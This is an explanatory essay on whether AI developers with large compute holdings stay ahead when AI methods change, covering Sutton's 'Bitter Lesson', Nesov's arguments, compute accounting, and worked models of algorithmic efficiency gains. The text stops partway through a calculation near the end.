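# Whether large compute holdings give an advantage under every AI paradigm

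## The question and the terms needed to judge it

AI developers differ widely in how much computing hardware they control, and people who study the industry disagree about how much that difference matters when the methods for building AI systems change. Some, drawing on Rich Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", argue that hardware is useful under any method, so the developers with the most hardware stay ahead when methods change. Those who doubt this point to methods that take few resources to discover or copy, and to shifts in what developers use their hardware for.

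The question comes up, for example, when one developer has ten times the computing capacity of its rival and a new method appears. An investor, a forecaster or an official who writes export rules then has to say whether the lead will last. A tenfold gap is realistic. According to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware and spending, the American developer Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

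To judge whether large compute holdings give an advantage under every AI paradigm, we first need to know what the leader is ahead in and what kind of paradigm change has occurred, both of which are less obvious than they seem.

### Compute and compute holdings

Compute is the calculation that AI chips do. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also uses the word for the chips, software and data centres. Most AI chips are graphics processing units, or GPUs, which engineers first designed for computer graphics.

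A developer's compute holdings are all the AI computing capacity it can use, whether it owns the chips, rents them or has them under contract. Holdings are a rate, measured in operations per second, while compute is the total number of operations performed. To compare fleets of different chips, analysts often convert them into "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100 GPUs with the same peak speed.

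Going from holdings to compute takes one multiplication, with one awkward term in it. An H100 can do at most about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, but no developer gets the maximum, because chips wait for data and for each other. Take 100,000 H100s running for 90 days at 30% of their peak. That gives

100,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.30 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

At 10% of peak the same chips do a third as much, about 7.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The two percentages are based on Denain and Wu (2026), who assume in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* 15 to 35% for the first stage of training and 5 to 20% for training by trial and error. So a training method can change how much calculation a developer gets from its chips, separately from how good the resulting model is.

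We count rented chips because some of the biggest users of compute own almost none. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute from cloud companies, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) explains. Its median estimate for OpenAI at the end of 2025 is 1.74 million H100-equivalents, slightly above the 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, though DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from about 1 million to 2.5 million. Counting only owned chips would put OpenAI near zero. It would also overstate DeepMind's compute, because its parent company owned roughly five million H100-equivalents but rents many of them to cloud customers and uses others for things like recommending videos. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) offers a guess that DeepMind gets slightly under half.

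Rented capacity can also move between rivals. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre of about 300,000 H100-equivalents owned by SpaceX, which has its own AI division. Those chips now count toward Anthropic's holdings, not SpaceX's. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month under agreements that run to May 2029, but either side can end them on 90 days' notice, according to a passage from SpaceX's stock-market filing reproduced by Willison (2026).

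A measure of compute holdings therefore has to include contract terms and start dates. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reported that Anthropic has $417 billion of compute contracts starting in 2026 or 2027, with terms of one to 20 years, and at least another $125 billion starting between 2028 and 2031. Capacity that arrives in 2029 won't help with a method that appears in 2026 unless the competition is still undecided by then. A claim of "ten times the compute" therefore needs a date and, ideally, a note on who could take the chips away.

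### What developers do with compute

Developers use compute in four main ways, and a new method may call on some of them much more than others.

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text or other data. According to Bengio and colleagues, it takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. It produces a base model, a system with broad knowledge that later training starts from.

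Reinforcement learning usually comes after that. The model tries tasks, such as mathematics problems with known answers or programs that must pass a test, and training adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. Each attempt requires running the model, often at length, which is one reason this stage uses each chip less efficiently.

Experiments are an easily overlooked use of compute because they don't result in a named product. Before a developer commits to a large training run, it tries ideas at smaller scales, generates artificial training data, and trains models that it never releases. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. By their estimate, only around a tenth of that went to the final training runs of the models it released, and most of the rest went to experiments.

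Inference is running a trained model to produce answers or actions, whether for customers or for the developer's own staff. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), which proposes ways to track how far AI is taking over AI research, counts these two uses separately because a shift towards the company's own coding and research agents could be a sign of such automation. Test-time compute is the inference compute used on a single task, and a developer or user can raise it to get a better result. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) gives the example of using 1,000 times the normal amount on a deep mathematics problem and the normal amount on a question that needs only intuition. By contrast, a model made larger by pretraining needs more compute to run on every question, including the easy ones.

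The split between R&D and inference varies by company and year. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between the two in 2025, according to Epoch AI's reading of reported figures. Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, and less than a third of that went to serving customers, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026).

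These proportions can change the size of a lead considerably. Suppose the larger developer has 100 units of capacity and uses half to serve customers, while the smaller has ten units and uses one to serve customers. The larger developer's lead is tenfold in total capacity but less than sixfold in research and development, where it has 50 units against nine. Suppose also that final training runs take 9.6% of the larger developer's research and development compute and 22.6% of the smaller's, which are Denain and Wu's estimates for OpenAI in 2024 and for MiniMax. The final runs then get 4.8 units against 2.0, and the lead is a little over twofold.

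Which of these ratios matters depends on which use of compute the new method relies on. The larger developer's total still matters, because it could take capacity away from its customers and lose the revenue. The two percentages also measure spending rather than FLOP. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more of the time than final training does, so a dollar spent on them buys less computation.

### What counts as a new paradigm

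A paradigm is a general way of building capable AI systems, such as pretraining large models or training them to reason by reinforcement learning. The word covers changes of very different sizes. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, an essay on whether AI progress must wait for a new approach, lists landmarks from neural networks in the 1950s to test-time compute in 2024. Neural networks began a new field, while test-time compute changed how developers trained and ran models they already knew how to build.

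Size is hard to judge while a change is happening. It is easier to ask which part of the process has changed, and there are four candidates:

- **A new architecture**, meaning a new internal design for the model, such as the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017 and which most leading models still use.
- **A new training method**, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's preferences between answers as the score.
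- **A new division of spending**, such as the move of compute from pretraining towards inference that followed OpenAI's reasoning model o1 in 2024.
- **A new kind of hardware**, such as Google's tensor processing unit, a chip designed for machine learning from the start.

Each of these changes threatens a compute lead in a different way. A new architecture may run well on existing chips but change how much a developer gets from each FLOP. With a new training method, the scarce resource may be something other than compute, such as human raters or tasks that a computer can mark. A new division of spending between training and inference can change which chips are worth having. According to Forethought's essay, training gains a great deal from having the chips in one place, whereas inference can run in many scattered data centres, so a developer that paid extra for one enormous site may have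 paid for something it no longer needs. New hardware is the most direct threat, since it could leave the compute-rich developer with a large stock of the wrong chips.

Real changes mix these kinds. The o1 model brought both a new division of spending and heavier use of reinforcement learning, so classifying it as only one kind of change would miss part of its effect on the demand for compute. Many improvements are not new paradigms. Cleaner training data, or next year's version of the same chip, makes the existing approach cheaper without replacing it.

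### Four claims that sound alike

Someone who says that compute wins whatever the method may mean any of the following:

1. Compute is useful under the new method.
2. More compute gives better results under the new method.
3. The developers with the most compute end up ahead.
4. This holds for every possible method.

Each claim in the list is stronger than the one before it, and people often defend one claim with evidence for a weaker one. For instance, if data centres stay busy after a change of method, that shows that compute is useful, but not who is winning. Two imaginary developers, Large with 100 units of compute and Small with ten, are enough to show how the claims differ.

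Suppose first that the new method is for reading handwritten digits. Compute is useful because training the model requires some, but accuracy has a ceiling. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) point out in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that digit readers have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s. Further progress hardly matters, so if five units of compute are enough to reach that accuracy, Small reaches it too, and Large's other 95 units improve the results very little.

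In another case, the task has no known ceiling, as with writing software, and every extra unit of compute improves the model. Small finds a method that does with one unit what used to take twenty, and keeps it secret. Its ten units now do the work of 200 old ones, while Large has only 100. More compute would still help either developer, but Small is ahead despite having less.

How long that lead lasts depends on how long the method stays secret. If Large learns it and gets the same benefit, its 100 units do the work of 2,000, and Large is ahead tenfold again. Epoch AI's essay makes the same point about any trick that helps both sides equally. A claim that a developer will "end up ahead" therefore needs a date and a measure. Pilz and colleagues distinguish a model's performance, a number such as its error rate on test data, from its capabilities, the real-world problems it can solve. They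 warn that capabilities may jump suddenly while performance improves smoothly. A developer with slightly better performance could therefore be far ahead in capabilities. They add that large amounts of compute don't guarantee a powerful model, because using them well is a hard engineering problem that takes talented people.

Finally, suppose that Large, the compute-rich developer, does copy the method within a few months and retakes the lead, as it did with the three methods before this one. Those four wins may be a good reason to bet on Large next time, but they can't prove that it would win under every possible method. The next one might stop improving beyond ten units, or need a chip that Large doesn't have, and a single counterexample would refute the claim.

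A person who has to judge one lead and one new method needs to know whether the developer with more compute will end up ahead on a stated measure by a stated date. They can judge this without knowing whether large compute holdings give an advantage under every AI paradigm.

The following questions help judge whether large compute holdings give an advantage under a given AI method. How much does the method reduce the compute needed for a given result, and does the saving grow or shrink with scale? What resources does it take to discover the method, and how soon could a rival copy it? Which uses of compute does the method rely on, and can the developer's existing chips and contracts supply them? How closely have developers' results followed their compute so far? Could the method need so little compute that a tenfold lead stops mattering?

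## The argument from the bitter lesson, step by step

The belief that developers with a lot of compute stay ahead when methods change usually comes from a short essay, *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). Sutton reviewed 70 years of AI research and concluded that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He is a computer scientist at the University of Alberta who helped found reinforcement learning and won the 2024 Turing Award, the leading prize in computer science.

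### What Sutton claimed

Sutton's general methods are search, where a program works through huge numbers of possible moves or answers, and learning, where it improves from data or its own attempts. The alternative is to write human understanding of a problem into the program. In Sutton's account, researchers keep choosing the alternative because it helps for a while and is satisfying, but then progress levels off and somebody overtakes them with a method that makes better use of more computation.

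He gives four cases. In chess, the program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had spent years encoding how people think about the game. The same happened in Go about 20 years later, once researchers combined search with self-play, in which a program learns by playing against itself. In speech recognition, programs that drew on knowledge of words, sounds and the human vocal tract lost a 1970s competition, sponsored by the US defence research agency DARPA, to statistical programs that did much more calculation. In computer vision, neural networks with few built-in assumptions replaced programs that looked for edges and other hand-chosen features.

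Sutton attributes all this to the falling cost of computation. A researcher planning a project of a few years tends to treat the available compute as fixed, which leaves adding knowledge as one of the few ways to do better. Over a slightly longer period, vastly more compute becomes available, and search and learning can use it. The cost is still falling. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips' performance per dollar grows about 49% a year. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times what the P100 cost in 2016, after inflation, but is roughly 200 times as fast.

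The history is messier than the essay suggests, because Deep Blue, the 1997 chess program, combined large-scale search with human knowledge. The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen points out in his notes on the essay that the program examined about 200 million positions a second but judged them by roughly 8,000 features, many of which came from expert knowledge of chess. One of them, about how much a rook is worth behind a pawn that may soon capture another pawn, was critical in the second game against Kasparov.

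The best reply on Sutton's side, which Nielsen grants, is DeepMind's later AlphaZero. It started with only the rules of chess, Go and shogi, learned by self-play, and needed no hand-made features. But Nielsen also guesses that the same approach in 1997 would have lost badly to Deep Blue. The trouble is that "ultimately" in Sutton's claim could mean five years or a hundred, so an investor with a three-year horizon can accept the whole essay and still not know which method to back.

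### From methods to developers

Sutton compares methods. He names no company and does not ask in any of the four cases whether the organisation with the most computers won. His later remarks on Go suggest that method and hardware can come from different places. He described AlphaGo, DeepMind's first champion Go program, as in some sense a scaled-up version of TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that Gerry Tesauro had written more than 20 years earlier.

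Deep Blue ran on custom chess chips, which were excellent for searching chess positions but would have been useless for training AlphaZero. An organisation with a large stock of them would therefore have had no head start in the next paradigm.

Some readers draw investment conclusions from Sutton's essay. Casado (2025), an investor at the venture capital firm a16z, argues in *Bitter Economics* that the direct consequence of Sutton's lesson is that relatively small teams with plenty of money for data and GPUs can turn large amounts of capital into working AI systems. That is a reason to fund newcomers. Others read the same lesson as a reason to bet on incumbents, the developers that already have leading models and large compute holdings when a new method appears. Which of them is right depends on things Sutton's essay doesn't discuss.

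To get from Sutton's claim to "incumbents stay ahead", four more premises are necessary:

1. The new method also improves with more compute, all the way up to the amounts that incumbents hold.
2. The incumbents' existing hardware can run it.
3. Incumbents learn of the method quickly and take it up.
4. Rivals cannot build or rent comparable capacity in the meantime.

The premises about speed and capacity together describe a race. Suppose a small developer invents a method, incumbents need six months to use it effectively (the adoption lag), and the inventor needs 18 months to match their compute. The incumbents then have both the method and more compute for a year. An inventor who can keep the method secret for two years would instead match the incumbents' compute before they learn the method.

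### Nesov's version

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, gave an unusually complete version of the argument in 2025, covering all four premises and putting numbers on the last.

Nesov argues that the bitter lesson applies even to a new method that might let a small developer overtake the leaders, because a method that beats the established ones with less compute will do better still with more. The inventor then has to find that compute. Giant data-centre campuses will stay scarce even if compute for inference becomes plentiful, and a developer with the budget of a country would still need one to two years to turn its money into working capacity. By then, the incumbents will have reimplemented the method at larger scale.

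Nesov estimated that a one-gigawatt campus, of the kind due for completion in 2026, would cost about $45 billion including chips and take one to two years to build. Nesov expected individual companies to approach five gigawatts of capacity within a few years, at a cost of about $200 billion each, including $140 billion for computing hardware. Ten gigawatts might follow in the 2030s. Nesov concluded that these costs already excluded almost all potential entrants in 2025 and 2026.

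Nesov cites reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, as evidence that incumbents copy quickly. After OpenAI's o1 and the Chinese developer DeepSeek's R1, all the main developers adopted the technique, and in Nesov's view those with the most compute turned it into capabilities most effectively. This is a good example but an easy case, because reasoning training starts from a base model, which the incumbents already had, and runs on chips they already owned or rented. A method that made both obsolete would be a harder test.

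Newcomers find it harder to catch up because the leaders' compute keeps growing. Training compute for frontier language models has been growing fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). If the trend holds, a rival that takes two years to match the leader's current compute will by then face a leader using 25 times as much.

Nesov doesn't expect it to hold. Nesov, in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, a running thread of short posts, estimates that the compute of a frontier training system has recently grown about 14-fold every two years while its cost has grown sixfold. Continued, that means a system costing $150 billion in 2028 and $900 billion in 2030. Once budgets stop growing, only cheaper hardware is left, which adds about 2.2-fold every two years. A two-year delay would then leave the rival behind by a factor of 2.2 instead of 25. So the lockout is tightest while spending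 is rising fastest. (It doesn't vanish afterwards. An incumbent that has stopped expanding can put new chips into its old buildings, while a newcomer has to pay for both.)

A lead in compute may also last longer than a lead in methods. Nesov argues that gains in hardware per dollar accumulate over many years, whereas most algorithmic improvements help only with the systems of their own time. Three tenfold improvements, each to a different kind of system, don't combine into a thousandfold improvement. A commenter replied that several important improvements, including the transformer, kept working at larger scales. Chips also age, so the incumbent has to keep buying new generations to keep its lead.

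The capacity premise looks weakest where Nesov assumes that a rival must build its own compute. A rival can also rent it, as Anthropic did when it took over all of SpaceX's Colossus 1. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. That is a roughly ninetyfold rise in the annual rate. The order of developers by compute can clearly change. But Anthropic's growth in spending took about three years, and the company had leading models and paying customers for much of that time, so its growth is weak evidence about whether an unknown inventor could do the same in 18 months.

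A rival may not need a giant campus either. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* finds it technically feasible to spread a ten-gigawatt training run over data centres near 23 existing gas power plants, joined by 4,800 km of fibre-optic cable. This helps a rival that can't find one large site with enough power, but not one that can't afford ten gigawatts of chips.

### Where the inference can fail

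The falling price of computation, which Sutton gives as the cause of the bitter lesson, also helps small developers. Suppose a developer called Large has 100 units of compute and another called Small has ten, and both keep their budgets constant while chips improve by 49% a year. In a little under six years, Small will have 100 units and be able to do anything Large could do at the start. Large will have 1,000 units by then, still ten times as many as Small. Pilz, Heim and Brown use the term "access effect" for the wider availability of old capabilities, and "performance effect" for the better results that the leader gets from the same budget. On a task with a performance ceiling, such as reading digits, the access effect alone can end Large's advantage.

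The best reply is that cheaper chips now explain only a small part of the growth. Fivefold annual growth is 2.3 doublings a year, and chips that improve by 49% a year account for fewer than 0.6 of them. Bigger budgets account for most of the rest, and budgets differ enormously between developers. This reply is strong, but it changes the argument. Sutton's argument relied on falling prices, which any researcher could wait for. If the advantage now depends on being able to spend $45 billion, the case for incumbents rests on their access to money, and the history of chess programs offers little support for it.

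A second weakness is that Sutton chose his examples after they had succeeded. He doesn't list the methods that used a great deal of computation and failed, so we can't estimate from his examples how often such methods succeed. A laboratory director in 1975 who believed in search and learning would still have had to guess which kind to buy computers for.

Nielsen also gives some counterexamples. Better algorithms from human mathematicians have contributed far more to factoring large whole numbers than faster computers have. The physicist Kyle Cranmer reported that in lattice field theory, a branch of particle physics, standard deep learning was close to hopeless unless researchers built the symmetries of the physics into the network. Sutton's defenders can answer that the trend held in four quite different fields over decades, and that the exceptions may disappear with more compute. Nielsen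 concludes that the lesson is a useful heuristic to consider alongside the evidence in each case.

A method can also use compute well and then stop improving. Sutton thinks search and learning in general can scale without limit, but that doesn't mean every form of learning will. For language models, the obvious possible limit is the supply of human writing. In the essay *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov expects natural text to run out around 2029 and mentions signs that reasoning training mostly brings out abilities the base model already has.

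However, incumbents have already moved compute from one method to another when they expected better returns. Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has risen by an average of 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived, so gains from the move to reasoning models, at least, didn't stop early. Incumbents can keep switching only if researchers keep finding new methods that can use the compute, and nobody can guarantee that they will.

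### Sutton on whether language models follow his lesson

Language models became dominant after Sutton published the essay, so they are a fairer test of it than the cases he selected. Many people regard them as its greatest confirmation. When Patel raised this view in *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 podcast interview, Sutton called it an interesting question but didn't endorse it. He said that language models use massive computation and improve with it up to the limits of the internet, but that they also build in a great deal of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. That would be another instance of the bitter lesson, and today's leading developers would be disappointed as the chess researchers were.

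Patel objected that developers could start from a language model and add learning from experience, as they had done to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton replied that in all his historical cases researchers could have started with human knowledge and then scaled up, but that in practice doing so had always turned out badly. He speculated that people become psychologically locked into the approach they know.

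This puts Sutton at odds with Nesov on whether incumbents would switch to a new method, the premise that matters most for a change of paradigm. Nesov thinks AI companies aren't meaningfully locked into their old methods, and the spread of reasoning models supports that. Sutton's examples are experts who could see the new method and still resisted it. The evidence may not conflict, since reasoning training let developers keep their language models, while Sutton's proposal would require them to start again. Incumbents have shown that they will quickly adopt an addition to their methods, but it is much less certain how fast they would adopt a replacement.

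Others dispute Sutton's picture of language models. Trask, in *The Bitter Lesson's Bitter Lesson*, argues that imitating humans saves an extraordinary amount of computation, and that learning everything from scratch would be like re-running evolution. If so, Sutton's alternative would need more compute than today's methods, which would favor developers with large compute holdings. ICLR Blogposts' *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* argues that games were a misleading model from the start. A chess program can generate unlimited games without human input, but people have to write text, and synthetic text comes from models that themselves depended on human writing. On that view, good human data is a scarce resource, and a developer can't make up for a lack of it just by adding chips.

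Sutton has since tried to build the alternative. At MIT in May 2026 he presented OaK, short for "options and knowledge", a design for an agent that sets its own sub-problems and keeps learning while in use. The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026) reports that he admitted having no large-scale examples, because neural networks still can't reliably learn new things without losing old ones. He said only that we have to see whether something supersedes language models. In July he announced a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. He also told a conference that artificial general intelligence might take another five, ten or even 20 years, according to Hu (2026), in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿*.

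According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, the company is aiming for a mind with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) that runs on 20 watts, about as much as a human brain uses. A one-gigawatt campus could power 50 million such minds. If the company succeeded and existing chips could run the mind, developers with large compute holdings could still run more copies, but a small developer could run a great many too.

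Sutton told Patel that the bitter lesson was "an empirical observation about a particular period in history" and needn't apply to the next 70 years. The claim that large compute holdings give an advantage under every possible method therefore needs other support.

### Which premises can be checked

Sutton's general claim is hard to refute, because a method that hasn't won yet may still win "ultimately". The four premises are easier to test, because each becomes an empirical question once someone names the method, the developers and a date.

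Training the new method at several sizes shows whether it keeps improving with compute, though only up to the largest size tried. Running it on the incumbent's chips shows how much of their peak speed it can use. Past release dates give a range for the adoption lag. Contracts and construction schedules give a range for how soon a rival could have comparable capacity, and an observer can compare the two ranges.

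The premise about adoption needs the most care, because past cases may not be comparable. A forecaster who uses the time incumbents took to adopt reasoning models to estimate how quickly they would adopt something like OaK assumes that they would abandon their language models as readily as they improved them.

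## How to calculate what a new method does to a compute lead

Whether a compute lead survives a new method depends partly on how much the leader and its rival each gain from it. Pilz, Heim and Brown's paper has a simple model of this that doesn't specify numbers, but an example with two developers can supply them.

### From money to performance

Pilz and colleagues split the path from money to performance into two steps. A developer spends i dollars on computing, and hardware prices determine how many operations, b, it gets for them. The quality of its methods then determines the performance, p, that those operations produce. With h for the hardware step and g for the methods step,

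b = h(i) and p = g(b), so p = g(h(i)).

Cheaper chips improve h, and better methods improve g. Each has an access effect and a performance effect. For example, GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. A firm with $460,000 could then train a model it could not have afforded before, which is the access effect. A firm that still had $4.6 million could train something better than GPT-3, which is the performance effect.

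On a graph of performance against spending, both effects are the same shift of the curve. A given level of performance now requires less spending (a shift left), and a given budget now buys more performance (a shift up). Pilz and colleagues therefore conclude that large investors can stay ahead even as their old capabilities spread to everyone else.

Their conclusion holds only if performance has no ceiling. It also rests on three simplifying assumptions, which they later relax: each developer's spending stays constant, all developers get the improvement, and developers can use only models they trained themselves. The second assumption is the most doubtful when a new method appears.

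### Two developers and one new method

Researchers usually measure how much a new method improves on an old one by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to match the old method's performance. If the old method needs 10²⁴ FLOP to reach a given result and the new one needs 2 × 10²³, the gain is 5.

The gain may differ between small and large training runs, so *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a function, f(C), instead of a single number. Training with the new method on C/f(C) FLOP matches training with the old method on C FLOP.

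If developer A trains with 10²⁶ FLOP and developer B with 10²⁵, and both use the old method, A's lead is tenfold.

**Both get a constant gain.** Suppose the new method has a gain of 5 at every scale. A now performs as if it had 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP under the old method, and B as if it had 5 × 10²⁵. The ratio is still ten, and it would be ten for any constant gain that both share.

**Both get a gain that grows with scale.** A simple formula for this is f(C) = kCᵃ, where k sets the general size of the gain and a sets how fast it grows. With a = 0.2, the gain rises about 1.6 times for every tenfold increase in C. To find the new gap, let x be the compute that a developer actually spends on the new method, and C the old-method compute that would give the same performance. Then

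x = C / f(C) = C^(1 − a) / k, and so C = (kx)^(1/(1 − a)).

A's x is ten times B's, and k is the same for both, so it cancels when we divide A's result by B's. That leaves A ahead by a factor of

10^(1/(1 − a)),

which for a = 0.2 is 10^1.25, or about 18. If B's gain is 5, A's is 8.9. Both developers are better off, but A's lead has nearly doubled and nobody has bought a chip.

(The 18 is in old-method terms. A still has only ten times B's compute, and B would need only ten times as much to draw level. The larger figure means that the difference in performance is now as big as an 18-fold lead would have made it before.)

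The formula also covers gains that shrink with scale, for which a is negative. With a = −0.2, A's lead falls from 10 to 6.8.

**Performance has a ceiling.** Suppose performance cannot improve beyond what 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP gives under the old method. If A and B both get a fivefold gain from the new method, A has the equivalent of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP but can use only 2 × 10²⁶, while B can use all of its 5 × 10²⁵. The effective gap is then 4. After a second fivefold gain, B also reaches the ceiling and the gap disappears.

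The ceiling may be technical, because the model has learned all it can about the task from its data, or practical, because nobody would benefit from further accuracy. Pilz and colleagues' example of a practical ceiling is a voice-controlled application that only has to recognise a fixed list of commands. They add that a leader can keep its customers after losing its technical advantage, for instance by building its model into products that people already use. In trading or litigation, by contrast, a very small advantage in performance may win nearly everything.

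**Only B has the method.** B needs a gain of more than 10 to lead. With a gain of 5, it reaches the equivalent of 5 × 10²⁵, and A is still ahead twofold. With a gain of 20, B leads twofold until A adopts the method. A's lead is then tenfold again if the gain is the same at all scales, or 18-fold if the gain grows with scale (a = 0.2).

The larger developer can also have a secret method. If only A has a fivefold gain, its lead is 50. Pilz and colleagues think this is common, because large investors can afford large research teams and have become reluctant to publish. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but published almost none of these details about GPT-4 in 2023.

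### The estimate that seemed too large

For some years, the standard figures implied that past methods had given a very large shared constant gain. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) fitted a statistical model to over 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Extended from 2014 to 2023, that trend compounds to a gain of about 22,000-fold.

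Ho and colleagues warned against taking the figure literally, to mean that a developer with modern methods could match a 2014 model with one 22,000th of the compute. They had not observed a gain of even 10,000 in their data, and they noted that some innovations might do little or nothing in small models. But their main statistical model made efficiency depend only on the date. They also tried versions in which the benefit of extra compute changed over time, and these fitted the data about as well, so records of past models were not enough to determine whether the gain was constant.

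Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, raised a different problem. Developers choose how much data and compute to use after seeing how good their methods are. If those with better methods tend to use less data, the fit understates the effect of data and overstates the effect of methods. If they tend to use more, the error goes the other way. The exponent that describes how error falls with more data is about 0.37 in controlled experiments but about 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' fit. Since the rate of progress is calculated by dividing by that exponent, Whitfill estimates, as a first pass, that Ho and colleagues overstate the rate about ninefold.

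Cutting the rate ninefold over the whole period would reduce the gain from 22,000 to about 3, because the cut applies to the exponent. That is probably too low, since Gundlach and colleagues directly measured a larger gain, even in tiny models. Whitfill himself points out that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons.

### What Gundlach and colleagues measured

Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000-fold efficiency gain by measuring its parts. They started with a transformer of 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same error. Most of the newer components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Their benefits also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains predicted that a modern transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as an older type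 of network, but the measured figure was 7.9. Even with generous estimates from other research for changes they hadn't tested, the total gain was less than 100-fold.

So they tested whether the missing gains appear only at larger scale. The older network was the LSTM (long short-term memory), which reads text one piece at a time and was a standard design for language before the transformer. They trained LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters and transformers of 1.6 to 29 million on the same kind of web text, tuning the training settings for each design and size. For each design, they recorded the lowest loss (a measure of error in predicting text) achievable with a given amount of compute. They then subtracted 1.9, their estimate of the loss no model can avoid because text is partly unpredictable, and fitted a curve to the remainder.

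The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale. It needed 7.9 times less compute to get within 3.4 of the unavoidable loss, and 29 times less to get within 2.5. At the compute levels of 2017, when the transformer appeared, the fitted curves give about a 77-fold gain.

We can put their curves into the two-developer formula. The reducible part of the loss fell in proportion to C^−0.067 for LSTMs and C^−0.093 for transformers. This makes a equal to 1 − 0.067/0.093, or about 0.28, and turns A's tenfold lead into a lead of about 24-fold. Ten times the compute lowered the reducible loss by 14% with an LSTM and by 19% with a transformer, so the new architecture increased the advantage of a compute lead.

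Later changes to the transformer had no such effect. Gundlach and colleagues also trained a "retro" transformer, with four components returned to roughly their 2017 form, and its exponent was 0.089. By the same formula, going from the retro to the modern version would turn a tenfold lead into an 11-fold one, which is close to the result of a constant gain.

The second change that depended on scale was a correction to the recipe for dividing compute between model size and data. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers to put most of any extra compute into larger models. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed, with a model called Chinchilla, that developers should increase model size and data about equally. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the benefit of this correction from published formulas instead of training models. The two recipes perform about equally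 well in the range that Kaplan and colleagues tested, but the gap between them widens as compute grows beyond it.

When the estimates are extended to 2023 compute budgets of about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the move from LSTMs to transformers gives a 352-fold gain, the corrected recipe 3.7-fold, and everything else 2.6-fold, which multiply to about 3,360. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the total to the first two changes, which depend on scale. That percentage is a share of the total's logarithm, the natural way to divide up factors that multiply. A 3,360-fold gain is 11.7 doublings, and the two changes supply 10.4 of them.

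Gundlach and colleagues estimate that for a small developer using 10¹⁶ FLOP, better algorithms may have brought only about a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's law would give over ten years. They conclude that algorithmic progress has helped developers with large compute budgets more than those with small budgets.

### How far to trust the extrapolation

Training a transformer with 29 million parameters as in these experiments takes roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The 2023 budget in the calculation is about 65,000 times larger, and developer A's 10²⁶ FLOP is 500 million times larger. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls this kind of extrapolation heroic, and adds that the lead author had little compute. The final experiments took three days on eight GPUs of a type Nvidia introduced in 2017.

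Small errors in the exponents greatly change the estimated gain over such a wide range of compute. When Gundlach and colleagues raised and lowered the difference between the two exponents by 25%, keeping the curves fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. A's lead is less sensitive. If the error is all in the LSTM's exponent, the tenfold lead becomes 18-fold to 34-fold. So the size of the historical gain is very uncertain, but its direction is much less so, provided the curves stay straight.

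The lines might not stay straight. Researchers have spent years learning how to train large transformers and hardly any time on large LSTMs, and Gundlach and colleagues accept that better settings could narrow the gap. There is also a precedent, since Kaplan and colleagues got their recipe wrong partly because they had fitted it to models that were too small. Correcting that mistake is one of the two changes that Gundlach and colleagues count.

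Still, there is some independent support. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, compared published training costs for translation systems from around 2017. A small transformer matched or beat an older system that had used 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, with 23 times less compute. A larger one matched an older system that had used 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, with 52 times less. From two such measurements we can estimate a:

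a = log(52/23) / log(1.2 × 10²¹ / 7.7 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 0.3.

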